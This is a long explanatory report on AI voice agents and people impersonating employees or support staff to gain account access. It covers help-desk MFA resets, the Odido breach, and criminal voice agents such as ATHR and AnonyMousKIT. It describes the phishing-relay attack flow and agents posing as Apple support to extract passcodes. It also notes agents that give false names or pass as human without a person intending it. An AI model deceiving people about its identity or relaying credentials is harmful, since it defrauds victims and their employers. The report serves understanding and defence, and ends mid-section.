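# AI agents posing as humans to gain access, and whether disclosure laws can stop it

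## What does it mean for an AI agent to pose as a human to gain access?

Impersonation to gain access is a kind of fraud in which someone pretends to be another person, or to hold a position they do not hold, so that an employee or customer lets them into something closed to outsiders. People have long done this by letter, by phone and in person. A system built on a language model can now write the emails or talk on the phone, and the person at the other end may take it for a human.

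Security specialists call the general method social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get access or information instead of defeating a technical barrier. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *social engineering* in its glossary as deceiving someone into "revealing sensitive information, obtaining unauthorized access, or committing fraud" by first winning their trust.

Attackers often want access to an account, such as an employee's email. Sometimes the target is a payment, and access means getting a finance department to release the money. MITRE ATT&CK's *Social Engineering* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists password resets and financial approvals among the things attackers ask for, and AI-enabled voice calls among their methods. The target can also be a code repository, where programmers keep a program's source code and from which a malicious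 change may reach everyone who installs the program. MITRE ATT&CK records a group called TeamPCP that impersonated the maintainers of Trivy, a security scanner, to push changes into its repository. TechTarget's *What are social engineering attacks?* also includes access to physical locations, so talking one's way past a reception desk counts too.

When an agent deceives an employee, the employee typically carries out the damaging action, such as a reset or an approval, using permissions they really hold. Because the action is genuine, the organisation's systems may record little that looks wrong.

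Most such attacks rely on pretexting, which means inventing an identity and a situation that make a request seem legitimate, such as a new hire locked out on the first morning or a supplier whose bank details have changed. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, puts pretexting at 6% of them, often by voice. It puts phishing, which uses deceptive messages to get people to hand over a login or open a malicious link, at 16%. Neither technique requires AI, and the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, brought its first case over financial pretexting in 1999, against a company that sold people's financial records. The agency alleged that the company's staff got the records by posing as the customers when dealing with financial institutions.

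Vishing is phishing by voice call, and spear phishing is a deceptive message tailored to one recipient using information about that person. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists vishing and pretexting as types of social engineering, but an attack can be both, because vishing refers to the channel and pretexting to the technique. For example, a call to a help desk under a false name is both vishing and pretexting.

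### AI agents and voice agents

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that pursues a goal over many steps and can use tools such as email, a browser or a phone line. Users often set the goal in ordinary language (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026), and the code around the model supplies the tools and a memory. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent agents. To be included, a system had to work with little oversight, make at least three tool calls in pursuit of a broad goal without step-by-step instructions, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague requests.

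A chatbot that drafts a deceptive email for a criminal to send falls short of that bar. An agent would send the email, read the reply and answer it. (Verbs like "pursue" and "pose" are shorthand here. Staufer and colleagues make the same reservation about their own vocabulary: they mean computational processes, and imply nothing about human-like intentions.)

A voice agent is an AI agent that holds a spoken conversation in real time. In the traditional design, one component turns the other party's speech into text, another works out a reply, and a third speaks it. Some newer models listen and speak within a single system. Businesses use voice agents for sales and customer service. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) describes building one from recordings of a human call-centre agent, so that the software reproduces how effective sales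 calls go. A fraudster could build a voice agent from the same components.

### Two claims in one call

Suppose someone calls a company's help desk and claims to be an employee named Maria. The caller says she has lost her phone and asks the worker to reset her multi-factor authentication (MFA) so that a new phone will work. MFA requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code or a device. If the worker agrees, anyone with the new phone and Maria's password can log in as her. The criminal group Scattered Spider has made such calls, according to FBI and CISA's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory that the two US agencies and their foreign partners updated in July 2025.

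The caller claims to be human and to be someone entitled to the reset. It may state each claim outright or only give that impression.

Callers rarely say they are human, because they don't have to. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of software that imitates a particular individual, notes that in ordinary, low-attention conversation people default to believing that others are who they claim to be. A natural voice that says "this is Maria" therefore claims both to be Maria and to be human. The claim to be human becomes explicit only if the worker asks. *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a proposal for building honesty about being an AI into models, treats "Are you a human?" as a question about AI identity, because no system can truthfully claim to be both. It also requires an explicit answer, so a joke or a change of subject would not count as disclosure.

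Either claim can be true while the other is false, which gives four combinations.

| Who is calling | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| A human | Maria, who has lost her phone | A thief who gives Maria's name |
| An AI agent | Maria's assistant software, which she told to arrange the reset | Software that a thief has set to get the reset |

Help desks have dealt with the two human callers for decades. The AI agent that calls honestly for its owner is newer, but it already exists in lower-stakes settings. Google (2025) offers users in the United States a feature that telephones local shops to ask about stock and discounts. According to TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?*, each call opens with an announcement that an automated system from Google is speaking on behalf of a user. The announcement addresses both claims truthfully. Anyone's software could make the same announcement,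 but Google tells business owners that its automated calls come from designated numbers, which they can check.

A thief's agent can claim to be Maria, which is false about both what it is and whom it serves. Or it can say that it is an AI assistant calling for Maria, which is false only about whom it serves. The second lie is easy to overlook, because admitting to being software may make the rest sound more believable. It would work only at a help desk that accepts requests from assistants, and more organisations will have to decide whether to accept them as customers start to send agents to open accounts and make claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) lists what an organisation facing such an agent does not know: who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent at all, how far that authority goes, and whether today's agent is the one the customer set up. Existing identity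 checks are not enough, because they identify the human but not the agent.

"Authorised" is also less simple than the table suggests. Maria may have told her assistant to sort out her travel bookings, and it may have rung the help desk about her MFA after hitting a login screen. She did authorise the agent, though arguably not for this. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues for a strong presumption that people may delegate their own access to an authenticated agent, as long as the agent stays within the scope the user set and the limits that bind the user. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, draws a similar boundary. An MFA reset is a hard case for that presumption because the second proof exists to tie a login to one person, and a company could reasonably insist that only Maria may ask to change it. To be authorised, the agent therefore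 needs both Maria's consent and the company's willingness to take the request from someone other than her.

Maria's assistant might also claim to be Maria, with her permission. Something close to this is already common online. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes agents that work through their users' accounts in a way outside services cannot see, and recommends credentials that name both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that uses it. An assistant that says "this is Maria" on the phone has the authority it claims, at least as far as Maria is concerned, but it still deceives the worker into thinking Maria herself is calling.

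### How an agent comes to pass as human

In the simplest case, a criminal tells the agent to pose as Maria. The agent falsely claims to be human to support its false claim to be authorised.

Lawful businesses let agents pass as human by omission. A company installs a voice agent to call its customers, the voice sounds natural, and nobody sets it up to say that it is an AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure behaviour for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. They relied on public documentation and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may well disclose in practice. Platforms that sell agents to businesses generally leave disclosure to those businesses, which creates openings for mistakes. *Disclosure By Design* points out that even a well-meaning company can add disclosure to its website and miss its phone system.

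Six of the 30 agents do more than stay silent and explicitly identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome-like browser on a home or local connection. The makers of one agent advertise that it browses "like a human". Passing as human to software is different from deceiving a help-desk worker, but the advertising shows that looking human can be a selling point in a legal product.

An agent may also pose as a human while pursuing an ordinary goal, without anyone having intended or overlooked the deception. For example, Maria might tell her assistant to get her back into her account without saying how. The help desk hangs up on automated callers, so on its next attempt the agent gives its name as Maria to get the task done. An incident involving the UK's AI Security Institute has made this possibility more than hypothetical. This matters for the law because the person who set the task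 may not have lied or knowingly broken any rule.

### A cloned voice is not a voice agent

News coverage of "AI voice scams" often treats voice clones and voice agents as the same thing. A voice clone is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person, and either a human or an AI may be choosing the words. A voice agent is an AI that chooses the words, and it may speak in a stock voice that doesn't imitate anyone in particular.

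An attacker needs less than 30 seconds of audio to clone a voice, according to the survey *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026). The survey's earliest example is from 2019, when deepfake audio of a German chief executive helped criminals take about $243,000 from a UK energy subsidiary. In May 2025 the FBI warned that criminals were sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages that claimed to come from senior US officials, to build rapport with the recipients before trying to get into their accounts. Both cases involve synthetic speech, but neither is evidence that a machine listened to a victim and decided what to say next.

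One example is ViKing, which *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) describes as a voice phishing (vishing) system that connects a language model to speech synthesis and a telephone line. ViKing is a research system, and in controlled experiments it got sensitive information out of people without a human doing the talking.

An attacker can easily combine the two techniques but may need only one. If the help-desk worker has never heard Maria speak, a clone of her voice adds little, and an agent with any plausible voice will do. If the target is Maria's own manager, the clone may be all the attacker needs, and a human criminal can speak through it. In that case, the caller is a person lying about who they are, so a rule about revealing that the caller is a machine fits the situation badly.

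### What a disclosure law addresses

A disclosure law requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system. The duty may fall on the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, or on the deployer, which uses it to deal with other people. In the help-desk example, the deployer would be whoever sent the agent to make the call. These laws differ in whom they bind and when, but they all apply to the claim to be human and don't cover whether Maria wants the reset.

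Such a law would not apply to either of the two human callers, including the thief. It would require Maria's assistant and the thief's agent only to say that they are AIs. The operator of the thief's agent is already committing a crime and has an obvious reason to leave the disclosure out. Even if the operator complies and the agent introduces itself as an AI calling for Maria, the duty to disclose is met and the attack can still go ahead.

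There is still a reasonable case for disclosure laws. A worker who learns that the caller is a machine can follow a stricter procedure or refuse the reset, and the laws also cover companies that never meant to deceive anyone. But disclosure helps the worker only if the caller obeys the law and the help desk has a stricter procedure to follow. In CX Today's *AI Customers Are Here. Is Your Contact Center Ready to Serve Them?*, written for people who run call centres, the worker instead asks whether the caller is authorised to act on the account and within what limits, which a human thief would also have to answer.

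## How does a phone call or message become a break-in?

Human callers already get into large companies by phone, and their results are the baseline for judging what AI adds. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026), a government agency, warned in May that financially motivated groups had shifted since mid-2025 towards deceiving employees and support staff. These groups get in without exploiting software flaws and often use no malware afterwards.

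Their attacks follow much the same course. The attacker researches the company, invents a pretext and contacts someone who works there. That person gives up a login, or a help desk resets one. The attacker then enters through the company's single sign-on (SSO), copies data and threatens to publish it unless the company pays. SSO uses one login for many of an organisation's services, so deceiving one employee can give the attacker access to all of those services that the employee can use.

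### The call to Odido

Police say a Dutch-speaking man called customer service at Odido, a Dutch telecom company, in February 2026 and posed as a colleague from IT. The first call prompted a warning to staff about possible fraud, but another call succeeded a day later, on 6 February, according to Hart van Nederland's *Nederlandse criminelen zaten waarschijnlijk achter megahack Odido* (2026).

rotterdam.nieuws.nl's *Nederland* (2026) reports the police account of the call. The caller said there was a problem and that someone had to log in to an internal system to fix it. He used so much internal terminology that the employee took him for a colleague. The details he gave led to a copy of Odido's login page, where the employee entered a username, a password and the verification code needed to get in. The caller then said the problem was solved, the two thanked each other, and the call ended.

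The employee had little reason to report the call, because a colleague seemed to have rung with a problem that was then resolved. Odido learned of the theft only when the hackers told the company, according to a headline in NL Times' *Voice of fake IT employee links Dutch criminals to Odido hack* (2026).

The attackers took records on 6.2 million Odido customers. Have I Been Pwned's *Odido Data Breach* lists bank account numbers, dates of birth, customer service notes, and passport and driving licence numbers among the contents. ShinyHunters, an extortion group, claimed the attack and demanded €1 million. Odido refused, and the group published the data.

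In September police broadcast a recording of the caller, hoping that someone would recognise him. IamExpat's *Odido breach* reports that a voice expert had concluded the voice was human, not AI-generated, and ShinyHunters called him "our employee". He lied only about being a colleague, so an AI disclosure law would not have applied to the call.

Police have since arrested suspected members of the group, though apparently not the caller. They detained a 24-year-old in Amsterdam on 15 September, but the arrest was not part of the Odido investigation, according to Politie's statement *Verdachte aangehouden in onderzoek naar hackersgroep ShinyHunters* (2026). In October the FBI arrested a Canadian whom insiders consider one of the main suspects, according to Hart van Nederland's *Hoofdverdachte hackersgroep ShinyHunters opgepakt* (2026).

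Odido was not unusually careless. Whittaker (2026), in *How a phone call allowed a hacker to steal millions of people's personal data*, lists Google, Cisco, the internet provider Charter and the phone company RingCentral among the victims of similar calls. Whittaker, a security journalist who has interviewed hacking groups, also writes that the best voice-phishing hackers do not use AI. This is one reporter's judgement, and criminals' accounts of their own methods may be unreliable, but it is consistent with the Odido recording.

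### From research to the phone call

Two reports from Google show how similar calls worked at many other companies. *Vishing for Access* (Google Threat Intelligence, January 2026) covers data thefts under the ShinyHunters name. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation that called itself BlackFile, which Google tracks as UNC6671. BlackFile used the ShinyHunters name at least once to make its threats more credible, but Google considers it independent. BlackFile emerged in early 2026 and targeted dozens of organisations in North America, Australia and the UK.

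An impersonator first needs to know enough to sound like an insider. Criminals already have much of this information. Mandiant's *Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), advice from Google's incident-response business, tells help desks to reject any request supported only by an employee ID, a Social Security number or a manager's name, because ShinyHunters has such data from earlier breaches. Someone at the company made the human decision that matters at this stage long before the call, by choosing to accept such facts as proof of identity.

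Attackers can also use the data from one theft to research another. In its ransom notes, BlackFile listed entire staff directories among the stolen data, with mobile numbers, job titles and the company hierarchy.

The pretext has to give the employee a reason to log in now. In January, attackers whom Google tracks as UNC6661 rang employees, posed as IT staff and said that the company was updating its MFA settings, according to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*. BlackFile's callers told a similar story or announced a mandatory move to passkeys. Passkeys are a form of login that would have blocked this attack, so an employee who remembered their security training might well have welcomed the call. The story also explained away any security alert that arrived during the conversation. The attacker then depends on the employee accepting the story without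 checking it with anyone else.

Attackers can also deceive the help desk instead of impersonating it. Mandiant has seen attackers pose as support staff from an outside vendor and persuade a help desk to approve a malicious application.

BlackFile typically hired people to make its calls. The callers often rang employees' personal mobile phones, which kept the conversation outside the company's security tools and normal support channels. The caller needs the employee to stay on the line, because the attack ends if the employee hangs up and rings the IT department on a number they already know.

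A phone call seems more likely than an email to lead to a break-in. In simulated attacks that companies run on their own staff, Verizon found a median success rate 40% higher for voice and text messages than for email. The exact number deserves little weight, because the voice and text figures come from only 35 campaigns and simulations don't go as far as a determined caller would.

### Why ordinary MFA failed

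Ordinary MFA is designed to stop a thief who has an employee's password but not their phone. In these attacks, the thief doesn't need the phone because the employee is on the call, trying to help, and uses it for them.

In the sequence Larsen and colleagues describe, the caller sends the employee to a copy of the company's login page. As the employee types a username and password, the attacker enters them on the real page. The real system then issues its usual challenge, which may be a code by text message, a code from an app or a prompt to approve on the phone. The employee assumes this is part of the setup and supplies the code or taps to approve. The real system now has a correct password and second proof, so it lets the attacker in.

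A six-digit code used as a second proof of identity shows that somebody has the phone, but not which page its owner typed the code into or who was talking to them at the time. Phishing-resistant MFA closes that gap because a security key or passkey responds only to the genuine site, so an employee on a copied page has no code to give away, however convincing the caller. Google stresses in both reports that the attackers exploited no vulnerability in any vendor's product.

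Once inside, the attacker registers their own device as a second proof of identity and can then log in without the employee. Many systems send an email when a device is added, giving the employee another chance to notice. According to Decipher's *Google Mandiant* (2026), attackers in the January campaign deleted that email.

### When the help desk does the work

An attacker can skip the copied page by asking the help desk for a reset, as the caller posing as Maria did. The attack then depends on whether one support worker believes the caller. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports that in several recent incidents support staff reset MFA for attackers or enrolled the attackers' devices. Phishing-resistant MFA offers limited protection here, because an attacker with a good story may be able to persuade the help desk to replace a supposedly lost security key.

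The best-known cases of this kind date from 2023 to 2025:

- MGM Resorts, the casino company, suffered weeks of disruption in September 2023, reportedly after a call to its help desk. In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission it put the damage to earnings at about $100 million.
- Clorox, which makes cleaning products, sued its help-desk contractor Cognizant in July 2025 over an attack in August 2023. The complaint alleges that Cognizant's staff gave a caller new passwords and MFA resets without verifying the caller's identity, and puts the damage at about $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services and not for cybersecurity.
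- Marks and Spencer, the British retailer, lost its online shop for weeks in spring 2025. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the attackers had got in through impersonation and that a third party was involved. The company expected a cost of about £300 million in operating profit.

A complaint is one side's account, and MGM's filing gives the cost without explaining how the attackers got in. Still, the amounts show how much damage a phone call could lead to before voice agents could realistically replace a human caller.

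### From one login to extortion

How much an attacker can reach depends largely on which employee they happen to deceive. ITPro reports that Google's analysts think the January attackers chose their target companies but then took whatever the employee's SSO session gave access to. That access depends on administrators, who decide how many services one account may reach and from which devices.

BlackFile mostly went after accounts at Microsoft 365 and the single sign-on provider Okta, and moved from there into connected services that hold customer records and support tickets. Its members searched for words such as "confidential" to find the valuable files first. They used software to copy files, and in one case a script downloaded more than a million.

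BlackFile had automated the theft but still paid people to make the calls. If AI can take over part of this business, the calls are an obvious candidate, because every attempt needs a person.

Attackers can also use a hijacked account to target more people. In at least one of the January cases, they sent phishing emails from a victim's mailbox to contacts at cryptocurrency companies, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attackers needed much less of a cover story because the messages came from a real colleague's or client's address.

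Finally, the company's executives have to decide whether to pay. BlackFile gave most victims 72 hours. It usually demanded millions of dollars at first, and often lowered the demand to low six figures once a victim negotiated. When victims stayed silent, it flooded staff inboxes, left threatening voicemails for executives and, in severe cases, resorted to swatting, or making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's home. Its leak site closed in May 2026 with a message that BlackFile was shutting down "under this name", which Google sees as a likely sign of rebranding.

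Verizon found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay, and that the median payment among the rest was $139,875. Extortion can still be lucrative. The FBI links ShinyHunters to more than 140 breaches and at least $70 million in payments (Ticong, 2026, *FBI Links ShinyHunters Arrest to 140 Breaches*). That averages about $500,000 per breach, although the total covers all the group's methods, not only phone calls.

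### How many break-ins begin with impersonation?

In the most widely cited figures, from Verizon, pretexting accounted for 6% of breaches (roughly 1,300 cases) and phishing for 16%. Attackers got in more often by exploiting software vulnerabilities (31%). Verizon also found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but that category is much broader than deception and includes ordinary mistakes.

The 6% probably understates what impersonation by phone achieves today. Verizon's data end in November 2025, before the BlackFile calls and the attack on Odido. Verizon also counts only confirmed disclosures of data, which leaves out callers who get in but are caught before taking anything. Its categories overlap too. The Odido attack combined an invented colleague with a copied login page, so an analyst could reasonably file it under either pretexting or phishing.

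Comparisons with earlier years are also difficult because Verizon made pretexting a separate category for this edition. Security Point Break (2026) notes that the change explains part of an apparent fall in the abuse of stolen credentials. Verizon still reports that pretexting has become a more common starting point for ransomware and extortion cases. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) links this to groups such as Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, which often work by phone.

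The other standard source is IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which counts money where Verizon counts breaches. It received 1,008,597 complaints about 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion, according to Security Point Break (2026). IC3 sorts these by type of crime. The categories closest to impersonation and its consequences, with the extortion and ransomware figures as CyberScoop gives them, are these:

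| Type of crime | Reported losses in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion |
| Tech and customer support scams | $2.13 billion |
| Government impersonation | $798 million |
| Data breach | $435 million |
| Extortion | $122.5 million |
| Ransomware | $32.3 million |

In business email compromise, a criminal usually poses as an executive or supplier, often from a hijacked mailbox, to redirect a payment. This category and the two below it in the table account for about $6 billion, or 29% of all reported losses. That total is a rough guide to the cost of impersonation, because it leaves out investment and romance scams, which also tend to involve a false identity. Most of the total concerns payments rather than access to systems.

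IC3's figures are close to useless for break-ins like the one at Odido because they don't record how an attacker got in. A help-desk call that ended in extortion would appear under data breach, extortion or ransomware, if the company filed a complaint at all. Many companies evidently don't, or leave out most of what the attack cost them. The $32.3 million IC3 recorded for ransomware across the United States in 2025 is less than a tenth of the damage Clorox alone claims from one attack.

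## What have AI agents done in real attacks?

Official crime figures sort attacks by what the victim lost, so they can't show how often AI played a part. The evidence comes from individual cases, and its quality ranges from exposed server logs to remarks by unnamed sources. The AI did very different jobs in these cases, though news coverage calls nearly all of them AI scams. In some, it wrote messages or code before anyone had contacted the victim, and in others it made a human caller sound like someone else. An AI agent did the impersonating only in the few cases where the AI held the conversation itself.

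### AI that writes the messages

Criminals probably use AI for writing more than for anything else, but outsiders can rarely prove it. The FBI's *Scammers Exploit 2026 U.S. Midterm Election to Perpetrate Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026), a public warning from October, describes scammers who use AI tools to generate realistic voices, images and written messages. The messages appear to come from candidates, government bodies or people the victim trusts. The warning gives no count, and one would be hard to produce because readers can't reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote a fluent email.

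Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes an open directory that the security company's researchers found on a server behind a cryptocurrency fraud. It held phishing pages, dialling scripts, fake wallet apps and lists of phone numbers. Saved prompts and command history showed that the operator relied heavily on AI coding assistants to help package the fake apps, disguise code and fix faults. An AI in that role never deals with the victim, so a duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine would not apply.

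### Cloned voices with people behind them

The largest reported losses come from cases where AI supplied a voice or face. On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of taking more than $129 million from companies. Authorities in Spain and the UK had arrested the men between June and September, and US extradition requests are pending, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026).

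The alleged scheme ran from July 2024 to February 2026. According to the indictment, as summarised in ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), someone posing as a company's chief executive asked an employee for help with a confidential transaction, then told the employee to contact lawyers at a large international firm who were working on the deal. The conspirators also posed as the lawyers and got the employee to wire a large sum to an account they controlled. They often targeted accounting departments (SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026)), and the indictment alleges that they targeted thousands of companies, according to CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*.

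The fraudsters were clever to add the lawyers, who gave any employee with doubts about an unusual request from the chief executive someone else to check it with.

Prosecutors say AI imitated the chief executives' voices or images on calls, but people seem to have done at least some of the talking. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), citing the official release, reports that one defendant mainly played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script for the part, including lines meant to stop employees from discussing the matter with colleagues.

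The release doesn't name the tools or explain how the imitation worked. It calls the technology "super intelligence", which AI researchers normally reserve for systems far beyond human ability. The alleged scheme requires nothing more advanced than voice cloning, which criminals were already using in 2019.

No court has tested these allegations yet. Prosecutors itemise six losses, at companies including two hospital systems, a Rhode Island bank and a pet food maker. By Bot Mutiny's calculation, these add up to about $31.9 million, a quarter of the alleged total. Prosecutors believe AI imitated the voices, but the public doesn't yet know how they reached that conclusion. A trial might bring out recordings and software that would settle how much the AI contributed.

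### The transfers from Fideuram

The theft of €95 million (about $108 million) from Fideuram, the private banking arm of Italy's largest lender, Intesa Sanpaolo, also involved a fake chief executive and a fake lawyer. This similarity alone doesn't link the case to the three men charged in New York.

In February 2026 Fideuram's then chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller, apparently a senior partner at a prominent law firm, then confirmed the request. The chairman told the finance department to make the transfers, mostly to accounts in China and Hong Kong, according to Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026).

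Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026), which follows *Corriere della Sera*'s investigation, helps explain why the chairman believed the story. The message said that technical problems prevented Intesa from acting directly. The sum was normal for such deals at a bank that manages €450 billion. Emails that appeared to come from the law firm then supplied the account details. Most importantly, the chairman knew the lawyer personally, and the voice on the phone sounded like him.

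That acquaintance is what made a clone valuable, because a stranger's voice would probably have ended the call.

Reuters called the case an "AI messaging scam" in its headline, but the scammers reportedly used AI to imitate the lawyer's voice on the phone, and anyone could have typed the WhatsApp message. The claim that the voice was cloned comes from two unnamed sources and from *Corriere*'s reconstruction, and the bank declined to comment. Neither account mentions a recording that an expert could examine. A skilled human mimic is therefore possible, but cloning seems more likely because the victim knew the voice well.

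The sources told Reuters the bank got back roughly €53 million and some €36 million is still missing, which leaves about €6 million unexplained. They also said Milan prosecutors are investigating a foreign national, and that neither the chairman nor any other Fideuram executive is a suspect.

Fraudsters had used the approach before. In 2025 criminals imitated an Italian minister's voice with AI and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer nearly €1 million, which the authorities later recovered. The best-known earlier case, in 2024, cost the British engineering company Arup about $25 million. An employee in Hong Kong was suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The fraudsters then invited the employee to a video conference, where a deepfake of the company's finance chief confirmed the request, and the employee paid.

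None of these accounts suggests that an AI decided what to say.

### ATHR, a voice agent for sale

Some thieves first tried automation by using a legitimate company's system. KrebsOnSecurity (2025), a security news site, reported on a cryptocurrency investor who lost more than $4.7 million to voice phishing. The thieves apparently made first contact with an automated call through Google Assistant, which can hold a two-way conversation. A human crew carried out the rest of the attack, using other genuine Google services to send the investor an email and an account-recovery prompt.

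ATHR, a criminal service, goes further because its software can run the whole call. The email-security company Abnormal AI found it on sale on cybercrime networks for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits, and described it in *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026).

With ATHR, the buyer gets victims to call by sending emails that look like security alerts from a company such as Google or the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Each email gives a phone number but contains no malicious link or attachment, so security filters have little to detect. When someone rings the number, the system passes the call to a human operator or an AI agent. The agent poses as a support worker, describes suspicious activity on the account and begins a fake recovery process, which ends with the victim reading out a six-digit verification code. During the call, copied login pages for eight brands can collect the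 victim's email address and password.

The agent's job is easier when the victim makes the call. People who dial a number expect to reach the company that gave it to them, so the attacker has already made the false claim to be authorised in the email, and the agent only has to avoid raising suspicion.

In principle, one person could therefore attack customers of several companies at once without hiring callers. Abnormal AI has weaker evidence that anyone has done so. Its researchers saw the agent's instructions and the operator's control panel. One screen showed 243 interactions and 12 active sessions, and another showed captured email addresses and passwords with the times they were entered. The company doesn't identify any victims or say how many of the interactions were phone calls, or how many of those calls were handled by the agent rather than a human. The captured logins aren't proof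 of real attacks either, because a seller has a reason to fill a demonstration screen with activity.

ATHR's seller charges $4,000 up front and takes a tenth of the profits. The commission is weak evidence that the product works, because the seller presumably expects some profits, but the seller keeps the $4,000 even if the agent turns out to be useless. ATHR also gives human operators an elaborate workspace for handling calls, which suggests that at least some buyers still want people to do this work.

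Abnormal AI says the best defence against ATHR is software that looks for unusual patterns in email, but it sells that kind of software itself.

### AnonyMousKIT and its 200 calls

There is much better evidence about AnonyMousKIT, a service that sells phishing tools to people trying to unlock stolen Apple devices. Apple's Activation Lock ties a device to its owner's account, so a thief who wants to sell a working phone needs the owner's login. The evidence is better because the service's developers made a coding error that exposed its logs to anyone on the internet. *Exposing AnonyMousKIT*, published in August 2026 by the security company SOCRadar, draws on the service's source code, four months of server logs, and records from its account with a commercial voice-agent provider.

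A subscriber enters the details of a stolen phone and chooses how to contact the owner: by email, text message, WhatsApp, recorded call or a call from an AI agent. The agent claims to be from Apple Support and to be helping recover the lost device. It addresses the owner by name, asks for the passcode and then directs the owner to a link to a copied Apple page, which collects the remaining credentials. The pretext is well timed, because the owner has recently lost a phone and may be hoping for news of it. The caller also knows which model it was.

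The records cover 200 AI calls between 31 August 2025 and 30 May 2026, of which 179 went to numbers in Brazil. They ended as follows:

| How the call ended | Calls |
|---|---|
| The person hung up | 100 |
| Silence until the system gave up | 48 |
| Technical error or busy line | 28 |
| No answer | 24 |

The median call lasted 22 seconds, barely long enough for an introduction and a question, so most people evidently told the agent very little. But the table doesn't measure success, because someone who gave up a passcode and then hung up would also be counted in the first row. Some of the calls may have been the criminals' own tests.

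SOCRadar recovered transcripts of 55 calls and published part of one. In that excerpt, the owner of an iPhone hesitates, reads out the passcode, confirms it when the agent repeats it and agrees that a text message with a link has arrived. Speech-recognition errors spoiled a later part of the call, but SOCRadar reports that the criminals got the credentials. It doesn't say how many of the other 54 calls produced a passcode.

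This transcript is stronger evidence than anything available on ATHR. It records a real person giving an AI agent what it asked for, apparently believing that the call was from Apple. The owner has not publicly confirmed the theft, but a transcript from the criminals' own account is more reliable on this point than a victim's memory would be. It is less clear whether the owner thought the caller was human. The agent had a woman's first name and a natural voice, so it seemed human, and the owner does not ask whether it is in the published exchange.

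AnonyMousKIT also ran a WhatsApp bot that presented itself as Apple's virtual assistant. This disclosed that it was software, and its one false claim was that it belonged to Apple. The persona appears in only four of the 200 call records, too few to show whether it worked. Still, it is a real example of a criminal agent that could satisfy a basic disclosure rule while stealing a login.

The 200 calls cost a total of $19.24 in AI fees, or slightly less than ten cents each. At that price, a criminal can afford to fail almost every time, yet subscribers used the agent surprisingly little, making about five calls a week over nine months. Between March and July 2026 alone, the service logged 691 attempts to send email from 13 templates, which needed no AI. Most of the work SOCRadar documents is ordinary phishing, although it calls AnonyMousKIT AI-powered.

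The AI calls then stopped at the end of May, while emails continued until late July and subscribers were still using the panel in August. SOCRadar doesn't explain why the calls stopped. The voice-agent provider may have closed the account, which would mean that a supplier's controls had interrupted a useful criminal tool. Or subscribers may have decided that a call wasn't worth two credits when an email cost one and a half, which would mean that the tool wasn't very useful.

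Other sellers offer similar software. Researchers at the security company Infoblox examined phone-unlocking services on the messaging app Telegram and found that AI voice calling was a common feature, according to *Your iPhone Gets Stolen. Then the Hacking Begins*. Sellers evidently think it attracts customers, but AnonyMousKIT's logs show that customers don't necessarily use it often.

### Surveys and complaint figures

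In a survey by the research company Gartner, 41% of security chiefs reported deepfake audio calls. The figure may be a fair estimate of how many companies think they have received such a call, but it doesn't reliably show how many calls involve AI.

The main problem is that the respondents, or the employees who told them about the calls, usually had to guess whether the caller was a real person. Fideuram's chairman heard the voice of someone he knew and noticed nothing wrong. At Odido, it took a voice expert and a recording to conclude that the caller was human, and companies rarely have either. An employee who gets a strange call on a bad line may report a nervous human as a deepfake, while a good voice clone or AI agent may never arouse suspicion.

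Guesses made after a loss are also biased toward blaming AI. Both the employee who wired money to a thief and their employer will find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by advanced AI than by a stranger with a good story.

Even if every answer were accurate, the survey would not show how common AI agents are. It counts a company that received one deepfake call among thousands of human ones the same as a company that receives them daily. "Deepfake audio" also includes human criminals who speak through a cloned voice, and it may exclude AI agents that use a stock voice.

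Complaints to the police involve less of this guesswork because they record losses, but they contain little information about the technology scammers used. The FBI's September alert, *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), reports nearly 61,000 complaints about these scams between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses above $1.6 billion. The scammers mostly made contact through unsolicited phone calls.

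The bureau had put losses from government impersonation at $798 million for 2025. If the two figures count the same kind of complaint, victims lost about as much in the first seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025, so the monthly rate was some 70% higher. The alert does not show whether AI caused the increase, because it groups complaints by the scammer's story, such as a missed court date or an expiring licence, and not by whether a human or an AI was speaking. More human callers, better lists of phone numbers or a few very large losses could produce the same rise.

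### How common is agent-run impersonation?

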